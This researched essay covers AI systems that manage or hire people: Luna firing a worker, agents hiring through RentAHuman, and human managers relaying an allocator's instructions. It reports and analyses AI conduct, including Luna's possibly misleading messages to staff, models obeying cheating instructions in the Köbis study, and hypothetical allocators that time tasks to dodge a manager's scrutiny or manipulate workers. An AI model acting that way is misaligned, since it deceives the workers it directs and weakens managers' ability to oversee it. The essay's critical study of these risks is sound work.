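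Andon Labs reported that Luna, its AI boss, had fired a human worker. It also said that it had had to remind Luna of its own rules before Luna acted, and it released logs that make the decision look less independent. These admissions deserve more trust than the claim that an AI fired someone, because they weaken the company's own headline.

The dismissed employee's account is missing. TIME, which agreed with Andon Labs not to name the employee, asked them for comment and got no reply. Only the employee could say whether Luna's messages had led them to think their job was safe.

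Someone outside the company could use the complete message history to find every false or misleading statement Luna made to its staff and mark whether each one favoured the shop or the worker. If Luna's mistakes were equally likely to favour either, the chance that 15 or more out of 20 favoured the shop would be only about 2%. Such a result wouldn't prove intent, but it would be hard to explain as bad memory. In the messages about lateness, however, Luna seems to have told the worker whatever was pleasant to hear.

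That mildness may not last. Petersson told TIME that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and to pursue goals, and that letting such models fire people might lead to a future people don't want to live in. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced it was opening up its platform, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Other owners could then put newer models in charge of staff without guaranteed pay.

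## RentAHuman: tasks whose purpose the worker cannot see

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for errands. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched it with Patricia Tani in February 2026, for tasks that software can plan but can't carry out, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a shop. People who find work there may not know who wants a job done or why, whereas Luna's staff know what their shop sells and who owns it.

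An agent on the site may send a worker only a description, a price and a request for proof. Such an agent is much closer than Luna to a system that only assigns tasks, and the worker has very little information with which to judge the task.

### How an agent hires someone

Workers create profiles with their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent connects to the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to use outside services, or through an ordinary programming interface. It can then search the profiles, post a job, choose among the applicants and manage the payment, as Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* explains. Somebody has to provide the money by giving the agent credit card details or a login, according to the legal paper *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026).

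RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, describes the steps from the client's side. The client sets the task, the place and the proof they need, then picks a worker or lets the agent pick one. A third party holds the payment in escrow until the client approves the proof. The platform adds an 18% fee, so a job that pays the worker $100 costs the client $118.

Before applying, a worker sees a title, a description, any requirements, the location, the pay and the poster's display name. The steps on the front page don't include giving a reason for the job. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026) describes a listing in Porto that offered €9 to walk in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it. Someone did it, although the listing gave no purpose. The purpose could have been an art project, footage for training a video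 model, or a test of whether anyone would do it.

### Who posts the jobs

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, made the first systematic study of the site. On 20 February 2026, they downloaded all 303 publicly visible job listings. The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars.

The site gives each poster an identifier that shows how the listing arrived. Of the 303 listings, 204 came through the ordinary web pages, 52 through the programming interface and 47 through MCP. The last two channels are meant for software, and Mehta and Deshkumar call them programmatic. Together they account for 99 listings, or 32.7%.

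AI agents may not have decided to hire someone in all 99 cases, because a person can post through a programming interface, and an agent connected through MCP may be passing on exactly what its owner typed. The figure could also be too low, because software can operate a web browser. Some of the posting does look automatic. One MCP account put up 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and one system told workers to send their results to an address that means "this computer", which a person is unlikely to write. That instruction was faulty, because a worker who used the address would have reached only their own machine.

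Workers had no good way to tell who was hiring them. The site labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. Display names didn't help much either, since one account used the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times.

The label was false if an agent had posted the job by itself, but it may not have changed many decisions. Luna's applicants had no reason to expect an AI manager, whereas people join RentAHuman because it advertises that AI agents will hire them. RentAHuman's workers might be more surprised to learn how often the client is a person. Liteplo says that people who run or use AI agents post most of the jobs, according to iProfesional. In a count it published in October 2026, 676 of 779 listings carried the label "human", 72 "AI agent" and 31 something else. Posters choose the label, and outsiders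 cannot verify it.

### Abuse that was plain to see, and errands that weren't

Mehta and Deshkumar each marked the listings that looked like abuse, then settled their disagreements. Afterwards they wrote seven simple screening rules, such as a search for certain phrases. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), all but one of which the two had judged abusive. The jobs involved creating fraudulent accounts, impersonating people, gathering information about places and people, inflating social media followings, getting around login checks and exploiting referral bonuses.

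The 17.2% figure is uncertain. Mehta and Deshkumar's counts for the separate kinds of abuse add up to only 35 listings, or about 12%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. They also tested their rules on the same listings they had studied before writing them, so the rules would probably make more mistakes on new listings. The data came from a single snapshot of a very new site, and more than half the listings dated from its launch week, when many people were just trying it out.

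Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence that people used RentAHuman for fraud. They found only suggestive evidence that agents acted in ways their owners hadn't approved, and no sign that attackers had hijacked any agents.

Much of the abuse also didn't depend on hiding anything from the worker. One listing for creating accounts drew 87 applications, and one for help getting around a login check drew 79. Some applicants may not have realised the work was dishonest, but they could see roughly what the client wanted them to do. Offering money for plainly dubious work isn't manipulation, though it may be a crime.

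The 12 information-gathering jobs are harder to judge. Seven asked someone to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another involved meeting a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold drink. These errands may have been what they seemed. Mehta and Deshkumar counted them because the same request could be one step in something worse, but that is true of almost any errand. The two researchers couldn't tell even with all 303 listings, so a worker who sees only one is unlikely to be able to.

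### How dividing a goal hides it

Suppose a bakery chain wants to open a branch opposite the small bakery where Ines buys her bread and drive the small bakery out of business. A manager gives an AI agent a budget and asks for a plan. The agent needs facts that someone has to gather on the street, so it posts four errands at ten euros each.

| Errand | What the chain learns |
|---|---|
| Photograph the price board | How low its own prices have to be |
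| Count the customers between eight and nine | How much trade there is to win |
| Buy a sourdough loaf and rate it | Which products it can beat |
| Ask what time the bread usually sells out | When customers go home with nothing |

Ines would happily do any of these tasks, and she might even think that rating the loaf would help the baker. She would refuse to help close the bakery, but nobody has asked her to. She agreed to photograph a price board, and three other people each agreed to a different task. None of them consented to the plan their work served, because people can only consent to what they understand themselves to be doing.

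The chain has hidden the fact that mattered most to her decision. She stands to lose her bakery, and telling her would have ended the deal. This doesn't depend on any weakness in her judgement, because it is reasonable to assume that someone who wants a picture of a price board wants to know the prices.

A client who disclosed the plan could probably still get the errands done by finding four people who don't care about the bakery. Dividing the job mainly helps the chain keep the plan secret, because workers who each know only one harmless fact can't reveal it. If all four knew the plan and each had a one-in-five chance of telling the baker, the chance that nobody did would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

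Dividing work has always kept people from seeing the whole of it. Someone who makes screws doesn't know where each one will end up, and nobody calls this manipulation. An agent might well split the bakery job without any aim of secrecy, because such systems ordinarily break large goals into small steps, and a short listing is quicker to write. As with any task description, leaving out the purpose is manipulative only if the aim is to stop workers from refusing.

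An agent that keeps whatever wording fills jobs fastest could drift into leaving out unpopular purposes, because people near the bakery would avoid listings that mention the chain's plan. It may still explain purposes that people like, since a worthy purpose tends to get more work out of them. An inspector could check whether the agent leaves out every purpose, probably just to be brief, or only the unpopular ones, which brevity would not explain.

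JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker, describes a more serious version. Several strangers each report one ordinary fact about a person's day, and only the agent and its owner learn the person's whole routine. The lawyer argues that any capable assistant can divide up a goal like this, but software can produce hundreds of errands in the time it takes a person to write an email. A human organiser would also have to find the workers and keep track of them, which has probably prevented many such schemes.

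### Project Maven

People have already done work of this kind for a purpose they might have rejected, though no AI agent divided up the job. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. The software learned from images that people had labelled. In 2019 the Intercept reported that Google had obtained labels through Figure Eight, a crowdwork company, whose workers didn't know they were helping a military drone project. Some people on such sites earned as little as a dollar an hour.

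The work resembled the experiment in which people clicked on cells in medical images. A worker who draws a box around a car cannot tell whether the picture will help improve a map or choose a target.

Google's own employees learned about the project. Thousands of them signed a letter against it in 2018, and the company decided not to renew the contract. The crowdworkers couldn't object because they didn't know what the work was for. Many might have taken the job anyway, since they needed the money and couldn't protest as safely as a Google engineer could. It is also unclear whether anyone withheld the purpose to stop them from refusing, because crowdwork sites often don't name the client. But even if the omission was routine, a worker who objects to military work still couldn't know to refuse it.

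### The "shadow boss"

In *The Shadow Boss* (2026), Lik-Hang Lee, a researcher at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, argues that smart glasses could take this much further. Lee uses "shadow boss" to mean an AI agent that directs a person through a stream of small instructions in their field of view, such as "follow this arrow". The agent breaks work into single movements and leaves out who wants them and why, perhaps on the grounds that context would distract the worker. A worker who knows only the next step does not know enough about the task to judge it. The agent also tracks where people are, so it can offer a job to whoever is passing.

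In one of Lee's eight scenarios, an AI agent working for a lobbying group offers thousands of people $100 each to wear a blue shirt and stand in a certain place from two until four. The agent doesn't mention politics in the listing. Drones film the crowd, and the agent presents it as a spontaneous demonstration for a controversial bill. Some of the people later discover that they appeared to support a bill they oppose.

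This wouldn't need smart glasses. For the job in Porto, someone accepted money to do something odd in front of a public building, on camera, with no explanation. But dividing a goal hides it best when the workers are few, work separately and have no reason to discuss their tasks. Two thousand people in blue shirts would soon ask each other why they were there, and a journalist could find the listing, whereas Ines and the other three bakery workers would never meet.

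El Español's *El 'shadow boss'* says the era of such bosses has begun. Lee is more careful and describes the scenarios as provocations rather than predictions. The scenarios assume that the glasses and the agents work almost perfectly, and Lee accepts that the harms are hypotheses nobody can yet measure. Warehouses already use glasses that guide workers to the right shelf, and agents can already hire people, so the argument depends on combining two things that exist separately.

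Lee's proposed remedies would be useful without the glasses. Workers could ask "Why am I doing this?", see which person or company was legally behind a job, and opt out of whole categories of work, such as political campaigns.

### Mostly publicity, so far

Sceptics think there is very little real hiring to worry about. When the site launched, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* said it was probably a gimmick. One job at the time paid $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it. Gizmodo counted about 70 connected agents, roughly one for every thousand workers. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work there and earned nothing.

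In *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?*, Wilkins reports that holding signs had become the site's typical job by March, and says the site looked less like a labour market than a platform for "guerilla marketing stunts". Wilkins describes how an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired a content creator in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea, then scolded him in public for failing to film the moment of release. The agent couldn't watch videos, so its human operators had told it what was missing. The agent said it had paid the man $270, but he said he had worked for two days and received nothing.

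The stunts continued into the autumn. iProfesional reports that someone in Budapest earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The job actually came from the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) described the platform's success in October as symbolic for now.

The numbers support the sceptics. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch and more than 787,000 profiles in early December 2026, so it gained far more people in its first two weeks than in the next nine months. Clubic saw a figure above 800,000 in September, higher than the December count, so the counter may not be very reliable. It also doesn't show how many people have ever been paid. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a listing in the start-up investor's directory, gives Liteplo's claim of 500,000 users and $20,000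 in monthly revenue after two weeks, which is four cents per user a month. In October the site had 779 listings, about one for every thousand profiles, though a single listing can hire many people.

But the purpose of a publicity stunt is obvious, since the client wants people to talk about it. A client with something to hide would post a dull errand that no newspaper would report. So the coverage is good evidence that the site is small and rather silly, but weak evidence of how often clients conceal a job's purpose. The shortage of work could also make concealment easier, because clients can ignore applicants who ask what a job is for and choose from the many who don't.

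For most workers, not getting paid is probably the more immediate risk. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The client never accepted the application, so no payment was due, but the page had gained a follower. Escrow protects workers only after a client accepts them. A client who invites applicants to do the work as part of applying, with no intention of hiring them, is practicing ordinary deception.

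### What would help a worker to see more

According to Clubic, RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible for what an agent does and for paying the people it hires. This may be hard to enforce when the worker doesn't know who the client is. The platform does control who can work. When the Iranian lawyer registered, it displayed a message that jobs were not available in that country.

Mehta and Deshkumar recommend showing workers whether each job came through the website, the programming interface or MCP, and warning them about risky types of work. They also want the platform to run their screening rules, which would have caught the crudest listings. But the rules are applied to one listing at a time, and each of the four bakery errands looks harmless on its own. The platform could do better by comparing jobs, since it can see that one account has posted four errands about the same shop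 in a week. A client could get around this by using four accounts, unless the platform checked who was paying.

Requiring every client to state a purpose would not help much. The bakery chain could truthfully write "market research", and Ines would learn almost nothing. She would learn much more if the listing named the chain, because she could then work out why it wanted a photograph of her baker's prices.

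## How much of an AI's influence passes through human managers

Agents on RentAHuman deal with workers directly, but in most warehouses a supervisor receives the software's plan and directs the staff. Suppose the allocator sends its plan each morning to Marta, who runs Ines's shift. Marta then tells fifty people what to do, and Ines may never see what the software proposed.

Marta could weaken the allocator's influence or strengthen it, and she could easily do both in one morning. She may filter out bad instructions, because she knows that Ines has a sore back and that the "urgent" box is going to a garden centre. But she may also give them more authority by passing them on, because Ines is less likely to ignore the person who decides her shifts than a handset.

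### Measuring pass-through

A human intermediary receives an AI system's assignments or advice and passes them on to others. Pass-through is the share of the system's influence that remains after the intermediary has handled it. Suppose that when the system sends a request directly to workers to take one more job, ten more in every hundred stay late than otherwise would. If only seven more stay when the request goes through a manager, pass-through is 70%.

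If two managers each independently pass on 70% of an influence, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of it remains. But the second manager may check less carefully because the first has already approved the request. If she passes on 90% of what reaches her, 63% remains.

Managers can also increase an allocator's influence by endorsing its requests. Suppose managers drop three requests in ten, but workers respond 1.6 times as strongly to a request from a manager as to one from a handset. Pass-through is then 0.7 × 1.6 = 112%, so the allocator has more influence than it would without the managers.

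The percentage also leaves out how many people a manager reaches. To steer fifty workers directly, the allocator has to find something that works on each of them, but if it goes through Marta, it only has to persuade her. If she has a 70% chance of passing on a request to everyone, the request reaches 35 workers on average, but on any one day it reaches either all fifty or none. A single refusal therefore protects the whole shift, though less well if the allocator can reword the request and try again. If Marta judged each version independently, the chance of her rejecting four in a row would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

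Whether low pass-through is good depends on which instructions managers stop. A manager who ignores 30% of instructions at random loses the same proportion of good and bad ones.

### What people change when they overrule software

The clearest evidence comes from packers, who are not managers but face the same choice between following the software and using their own judgment. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages.

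Workers departed from the algorithm's packing instructions for two kinds of reasons. Sometimes they knew something the algorithm didn't and had a better solution. At other times they couldn't or didn't want to follow a complicated instruction exactly, and often used a larger box instead. Only the first kind of change improved on the algorithm, and overall the changes made packing slower.

Most of the instructions were presumably fine, so 94.2% can't be read as the share of bad instructions that get through. Someone who counts a manager's corrections learns little about how well the manager filters out bad instructions. Marta might change 6% of the plan every day and still miss the only assignment that needed changing.

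Store managers have shown similar habits. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that managers put off ordering stock when an algorithm recommended it and rushed to order when it didn't. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) studied human changes to an algorithm's prices in two field experiments covering about 700,000 products at a large European online retailer. Some changes improved the company's results and others harmed them. Software could predict which changes would help, so the company could keep those and block the rest. That would make sense for prices, where everyone can agree on what counts as a good result, but not for Marta's objections to a rota. Software that judged her objections by parcel counts would block any that lowered the count, including those made for the workers' sake.

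Sun and colleagues also built an algorithm that predicted when packers were likely to switch to a larger box and adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, this cut the share of these packages that packers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut the packages' average packing time by 4.5%. Everyone gained, because the algorithm changed instructions that packers were likely to overrule anyway.

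An allocator could use the same kind of prediction to avoid a manager's scrutiny. If Marta strikes out late jobs on Mondays, when she reads the plan closely, a system that learns from what she approves could move them to Thursdays, when she reads it less closely, even if no one intended it.

She also has little time to check each assignment. Fifty workers with twenty jobs each a day means a thousand assignments, so even if she did nothing else for eight hours, she could spend only about 29 seconds on each. In practice she would approve most of the plan in one go.

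How much of the allocator's influence gets past her probably depends on the method it uses. She can easily reword a job description that sounds false. The order of jobs and the timing of bonuses are harder to question, because no single assignment looks wrong. But she sees all fifty schedules and Ines sees only one, so if she thinks to look, she is much better placed than Ines to notice that the same person gets a short job at 5:55 every evening.

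### Influence that stays with the manager

A manager can filter out an AI's influence only if she hasn't absorbed it herself. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify pictures of tissue for an invented disease, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. Some had help from what they believed was an AI, which was right about most pictures but always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light. People working alone seldom made mistakes on these pictures.

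In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who had the AI's help got 35% of these pictures wrong, compared with 6% of those who worked alone. After the researchers took the AI away, the people who had used it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% in the other group. The gap between the groups therefore fell from 29 percentage points to 13, so about 45% of the AI's influence remained. When shown new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, people who had used the AI were also more likely than the other group to classify them the way it had classified the misleading ones.

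Of the people with AI help, 58% had noticed mistakes in its advice, so most of them weren't simply fooled. In a third experiment, 81% of participants noticed mistakes. Half of the participants started with the AI, and they made almost as many errors without it afterward as they had made with it. The other half did the task alone first, but that practice didn't protect them. Their error rate on the misleading pictures rose from 7% to 37% once the AI started advising them.

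Warnings help somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave 175 students the same kind of task. Some learned beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy.

| | Errors with the AI's advice | Errors after it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% |
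| 2026, no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2026, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 2026, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

These figures cover only the misleading pictures. The differences between the 2026 groups after the AI was removed could be due to chance, although a general warning also reduced the lasting bias in a further experiment. In the last experiment, people who had read a warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it. The students who received no information gave the most accurate estimate of how often the AI was wrong, about 22%, but followed it more than the others. Marta could likewise know exactly how unreliable the allocator is and still pass on its mistakes.

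These participants were judging invented tissue samples and had no experience of the work. A supervisor who knows her staff has other evidence and may find out within days that an assignment was a mistake. She will take much longer to find out, if she ever does, that the software has given her a low opinion of someone. If the allocator keeps Ines away from difficult jobs for a year, Marta may come to think that Ines can't do them, and Ines will have no chance to show that she can.

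The influence can also grow as it moves between people and software. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers said "sad" 65% of the time, because exaggerating a slight tendency in inconsistent data made its predictions more accurate. New participants were shown the AI's answers after giving their own, and their rate of "sad" answers rose from about 50% before they saw them to 61% by the end.

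Glickman and Sharot also ran a chain of only people. People who had studied the first group's answers said "sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group's 53%, and people who then saw this second group's answers didn't become more biased. A person in the middle of the chain therefore biased others less than an AI did in the same position. But that person had learned from other people, while Marta learns from the allocator.

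In another of their experiments, 120 people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from several algorithms. An accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates by about as much as a biased one distorted them, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them much more. If managers make the same mistake, they will mainly report the influence they approve of when asked whether the software has affected their judgement.

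Asking for the software's reasons may not protect managers from manipulation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin gave people an AI's recommendations with explanations of which facts had counted for and against each one. Some people saw ordinary explanations, and others saw explanations that the researchers had altered to steer their decisions, without changing the recommendations. People who saw altered explanations judged less fairly between men and women when guessing incomes, and between Black and white defendants when predicting who would reoffend. They rated their explanations no less transparent or useful than the other group rated the ordinary ones.

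The researchers could also alter explanations to help people, which made decisions more accurate in three of the four tasks. People didn't notice these changes either. So a manager who conscientiously reads the explanation before approving an assignment may be giving the system another way to influence her, even though the explanation is supposed to help her check the assignment.

### When the order comes from a person

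When a manager passes on an AI's instruction unchanged, the worker still receives it from a person instead of a program. In an online experiment, 491 people played a human resources officer at a company that was cutting pay. Each suggested a cut for Jamie Williams, a personal assistant with a two-year-old child. A supervisor then instructed them to cut Williams's pay by $4,151, an unusually large amount, because Williams, as a single parent, would probably miss more work than other employees. For half the participants, the supervisor was a person named Alex Davie, and for the other half it was a program named CompNet. In both cases, the supervisor would decide the officer's evaluations and promotions.

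Participants moved 31% of the way from their first suggestion towards the supervisor's figure when the supervisor was human, and 24% when it was a program. They thought the program less able to plan, reason or feel, which seemed to explain part of the difference. The gap was especially large among people who usually obey their bosses without question, so those most likely to carry out a bad order from a manager were relatively resistant to one from a program. The researchers found the same resistance to AI supervisors in a later experiment with money at stake.

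These figures allow a rough estimate of how relaying an order through a person might change its effect. Suppose an officer first suggests a cut of $1,000. If CompNet gives the order directly, the officer adds 24% of the remaining $3,151, or about $756. If Davie receives CompNet's figure and gives it to the officer as his own, the officer adds 31%, or about $977. Pass-through is 977/756, or 129%.

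But suppose Davie thinks about the figure first and is influenced by it as much as the participants were. He also starts at $1,000, moves to $1,756, and gives that figure to the officer. The officer then adds only 31% of $756, about $234, so pass-through falls to 31%. Davie can therefore amplify the software's influence or stop most of it, depending on whether he makes up his own mind before he speaks. Nobody tested this chain, and the calculation assumes that Davie reacts to CompNet as the participants did.

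Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also followed ethical recommendations less when they came from an AI, because they worried less about what an AI would think of them. This suggests that a manager's endorsement would make people more likely to follow an AI's instruction, whether or not the instruction is a good one.

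Glickman and Sharot's results suggest the opposite. In two more versions of the faces experiment, they told people either that the AI's answers came from another participant or that another participant's answers came from an AI.

| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
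| AI | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Person | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Person | Person | 11% | 0.9 points |

When the AI's answers were presented as a person's, participants were roughly half as likely to give in during a disagreement, and they picked up about 40% less bias. By this measure, pass-through is 50% to 60% when the answers carry a human name, instead of 129%.

Both results can be right. The person in the faces experiment was a stranger with no authority and no special skill at reading faces, and people may well expect a computer to be better at averaging twelve faces. Davie was a boss, and the question was whether to treat someone unfairly. If that explains the difference, Marta's name would add little weight when she passes on the allocator's estimate of how long a job takes, but a good deal when she tells Ines to report a colleague for being slow.

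People's responses also depend on whom the instruction hurts. In *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer when it came from an AI than from a human, and were more willing to accept it. Players in the Minecraft workplace likewise tolerated lower pay from one of its AI managers. So people may accept unfavourable decisions about themselves more readily from software, but be more willing to harm someone else when a person gives the order.

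A human manager limits a system's influence only if the system can't bypass her. An allocator that could choose its route would benefit from both tendencies. It could announce a smaller bonus on the handset and have Marta ask someone to cover for a colleague it had sent home. It could send a request with a pass-through of 50% directly to keep the full effect, and send one with a pass-through of 129% through her to increase the effect.

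### Delegation and blame

Marta's willingness to stop a bad instruction depends partly on who will get the blame for it. Scientific American reports that, in earlier studies, people who delegated a task felt less guilty about any unethical behaviour that resulted, because they shared the responsibility with whoever did the task.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest throughout. Others had a program report for them. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to write an exact rule for each number, and about 50% did when they chose example data for the program to learn from.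 When they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

The people who set the dial never had to tell the program to lie, because they could ask for profit and leave the method to the program. An employer who sets a work-allocation system to maximise parcels is in much the same position, and few people would think of that as asking for anything dishonest.

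In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for another person or a language model. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all now old, so current models may behave differently. A warning that explicitly forbade the particular kind of cheating reduced it most, and general reminders about honesty had much less effect.

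These instructions went from a human to a machine or another human, while an allocator's go from software to a human. They therefore can't show how often Marta would pass on a dishonest order from software. But they do suggest that more dishonest orders would reach workers if a company replaced her with another AI. If a human passes on 40% of orders to cheat and a machine passes on 95%, replacing the human with the machine more than doubles the number that get through.

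Unlike the human agents in these experiments, managers often have to justify a refusal. In the interviews for *From Tool to Agent*, a recruiting director said the software's recommendation became the starting point, so that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". At a restaurant chain, someone came in weekly to check that workers were following the system.

A sensible manager can end up passing on instructions she believes are wrong if she has to explain herself only when she overrules the software. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 60% chance that an assignment is a mistake. If she follows it and it is a mistake, most people will blame the software, and she gets one point of trouble. If she overrules it and it was right, she has to explain herself, which is three points of trouble. On average, following it brings her 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points and overruling it brings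 her 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. It is in her interest to overrule the software only when she is more than 75% sure that it is wrong. Having her own manager ask for reasons in both cases would help her more than better information about the assignment.

Others are blamed for decisions they pass on but can't change. Bankers in the same interviews had to tell customers that an automated system had refused them a loan, and when customers asked why, the bankers often didn't know. Some described bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters. They would have taken these causes into account themselves, but the system gave bankers little opportunity to record them, so they couldn't use what they knew to filter its decisions.

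Managing people and AI together can also encourage leaders to think that right and wrong depend on the situation, which raises the risk of unethical behaviour, according to *Beyond Efficiency* in the Journal of Management Studies. If that happens in ordinary workplaces, working with AI may weaken the conscience of a manager whom the company relies on to check its software.

### When the manager becomes the messenger

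Suppose the allocator learns that Ines stays late for a short job and puts one on Marta's list for 5:55. Marta assumes that a truck is waiting and asks Ines to do it as a favour. Marta hasn't lied, because she believes there is a good reason. Ines now has two false assumptions instead of one: that the job depends on the trucks and that her supervisor has checked. If she asks why it can't wait until morning, Marta will probably make up a plausible reason without noticing. The system is still manipulating Ines, as it was when it sent the job straight to her handset, but Marta is better described as another target than as an accomplice.

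Some employees already suspect that their bosses pass on a machine's decisions. In IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'*, a lawyer at a legal technology start-up says her manager based hiring and firing decisions solely on his conversations with ChatGPT. She says the company's strategy changed every week and that she had three job titles while she was there. The article's accounts come from unnamed people who had reason to resent their bosses, so they can't show how common this is or how closely the managers followed the advice.

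In her account, the manager required staff to discuss their ideas with the AI before they spoke to him, so it could influence what they told him as well as what he told them. Even an objection to one of its suggestions would have had to go through it first. The employees found out what was happening because they could read his conversations through shared accounts. Most workers don't have that access, and they can't discount an instruction for coming from software if they don't know that it did.

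A chatbot's advice also depends heavily on what the manager asks. Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee, for example, depended on a human's hint. An employee who reads only the final recommendation can't tell whether the manager influenced the chatbot or the chatbot influenced the manager.

*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "manager clone" for an AI agent trained on a manager's messages and decisions to act on the manager's behalf. A clone would deal with workers in the manager's name, without the manager in between. Some executives have released AI versions of themselves, and companies such as Zoom have tried digital stand-ins for meetings. In the paper's six workshops, 23 managers and workers imagined workplaces where clones were normal. They thought clones could attend meetings and pass on information, but worried about who would be accountable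 and whether people could still trust what a manager told them.

Those workshops explored people's hopes and fears about systems most of them had never used, so they aren't evidence of what clones do. But a manager would be most likely to increase an AI's influence when the AI is the manager's clone. If Marta's clone sends Ines a message in Marta's usual style, Ines may give it the weight she gives to Marta, although Marta had no chance to read or stop it. Using the figures from the pay-cut experiment, Marta would filter out nothing and her name would multiply the message's effect by 1.29. If Ines knew that the message came from a clone, she might treat it like any other message from software, so labelling clones clearly would probably remove much of the extra influence.

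### Following an instruction all the way

None of these studies followed an instruction from an allocator through a manager to a worker and measured how much of the allocator's influence remained. The packers and store managers received instructions from software but didn't pass them on to anyone. In the pay-cut experiment, the human supervisor wasn't relaying a program's order. Glickman and Sharot changed the label on an AI's answers, but no person chose which answers to pass on. The bankers stood between the software and their customers, but interviews can't show what the customers would have done if the software had dealt with them directly.

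Multiplying figures from separate experiments on filtering and endorsement is a poor substitute for studying the two together, because they may be related. Staff may also trust a manager who filters well, in which case the few bad instructions that get past her would have an unusually strong effect.

A proper test would need four groups of workers. Two would receive assignments straight from the allocator, and two would receive them from a manager who could change them. Within each pair, one group's allocator would try to steer people towards an unpopular job and the other's wouldn't. The neutral groups are necessary because people may work differently for a manager whatever the software proposes. If y is the share of workers who accept the unpopular job, then

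pass-through = (y through a manager, steered − y through a manager, neutral) / (y direct, steered − y direct, neutral)

Suppose 50% of workers accept the job without steering, 60% accept it when the allocator steers them directly, and 57% accept it when the steering goes through a manager. Pass-through is then 70%, because 7 of the 10 percentage points remain. To have an 80% chance of telling this apart from 100%, the researchers would need about 8,600 job offers in each group. At twenty offers a day each, Ines and her 49 colleagues would supply that many in nine days. But they all work for Marta, so the researchers would learn very little about managers in general. The test would need dozens of managers in each group, which only a large employer could easily provide.

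An employer could start more simply by keeping both the allocator's proposals and the instructions managers gave. Comparing the two would show which kinds of assignment managers stop and whether they stop fewer over time. The comparison wouldn't show how much a manager's endorsement adds, because that would require some workers to receive the same instruction without the endorsement.

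## How European and American law treats automated task assignment

An employer that kept both its allocator's proposals and its managers' final instructions would have good evidence of any steering, but it might not be legally required to show it to anyone. Whether it is depends on where the worker is, and often on whether the law counts them as an employee.

An invented case can test the rules. Karim delivers meals by bicycle for a platform that treats him as self-employed. The platform's assignment software has learned that couriers tend to open the app's earnings page a few minutes before they log off, so it gives each well-paid order to a nearby courier who has just opened that page. Karim gets poor offers all evening, checks his total, and then sees a €15 job. He thinks the evening is picking up, so he stays. Because more couriers are sharing the same number of orders, he needs seven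 hours to earn the €90 he would otherwise earn in six, and his pay falls from €15 an hour to about €12.90.

This counts as manipulation under the four-question test. The platform hides why the good job came when it did, and exploits Karim's habit of judging the evening by his latest offer. He loses an hour a day. If the app showed him the reason, he would open the earnings page at the start of his shift.

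### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) comes closest to dealing with Karim's problem. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work through an app or website at a customer's request. It doesn't cover the warehouse where Ines works, even if the software is similar, because her employer isn't such a platform.

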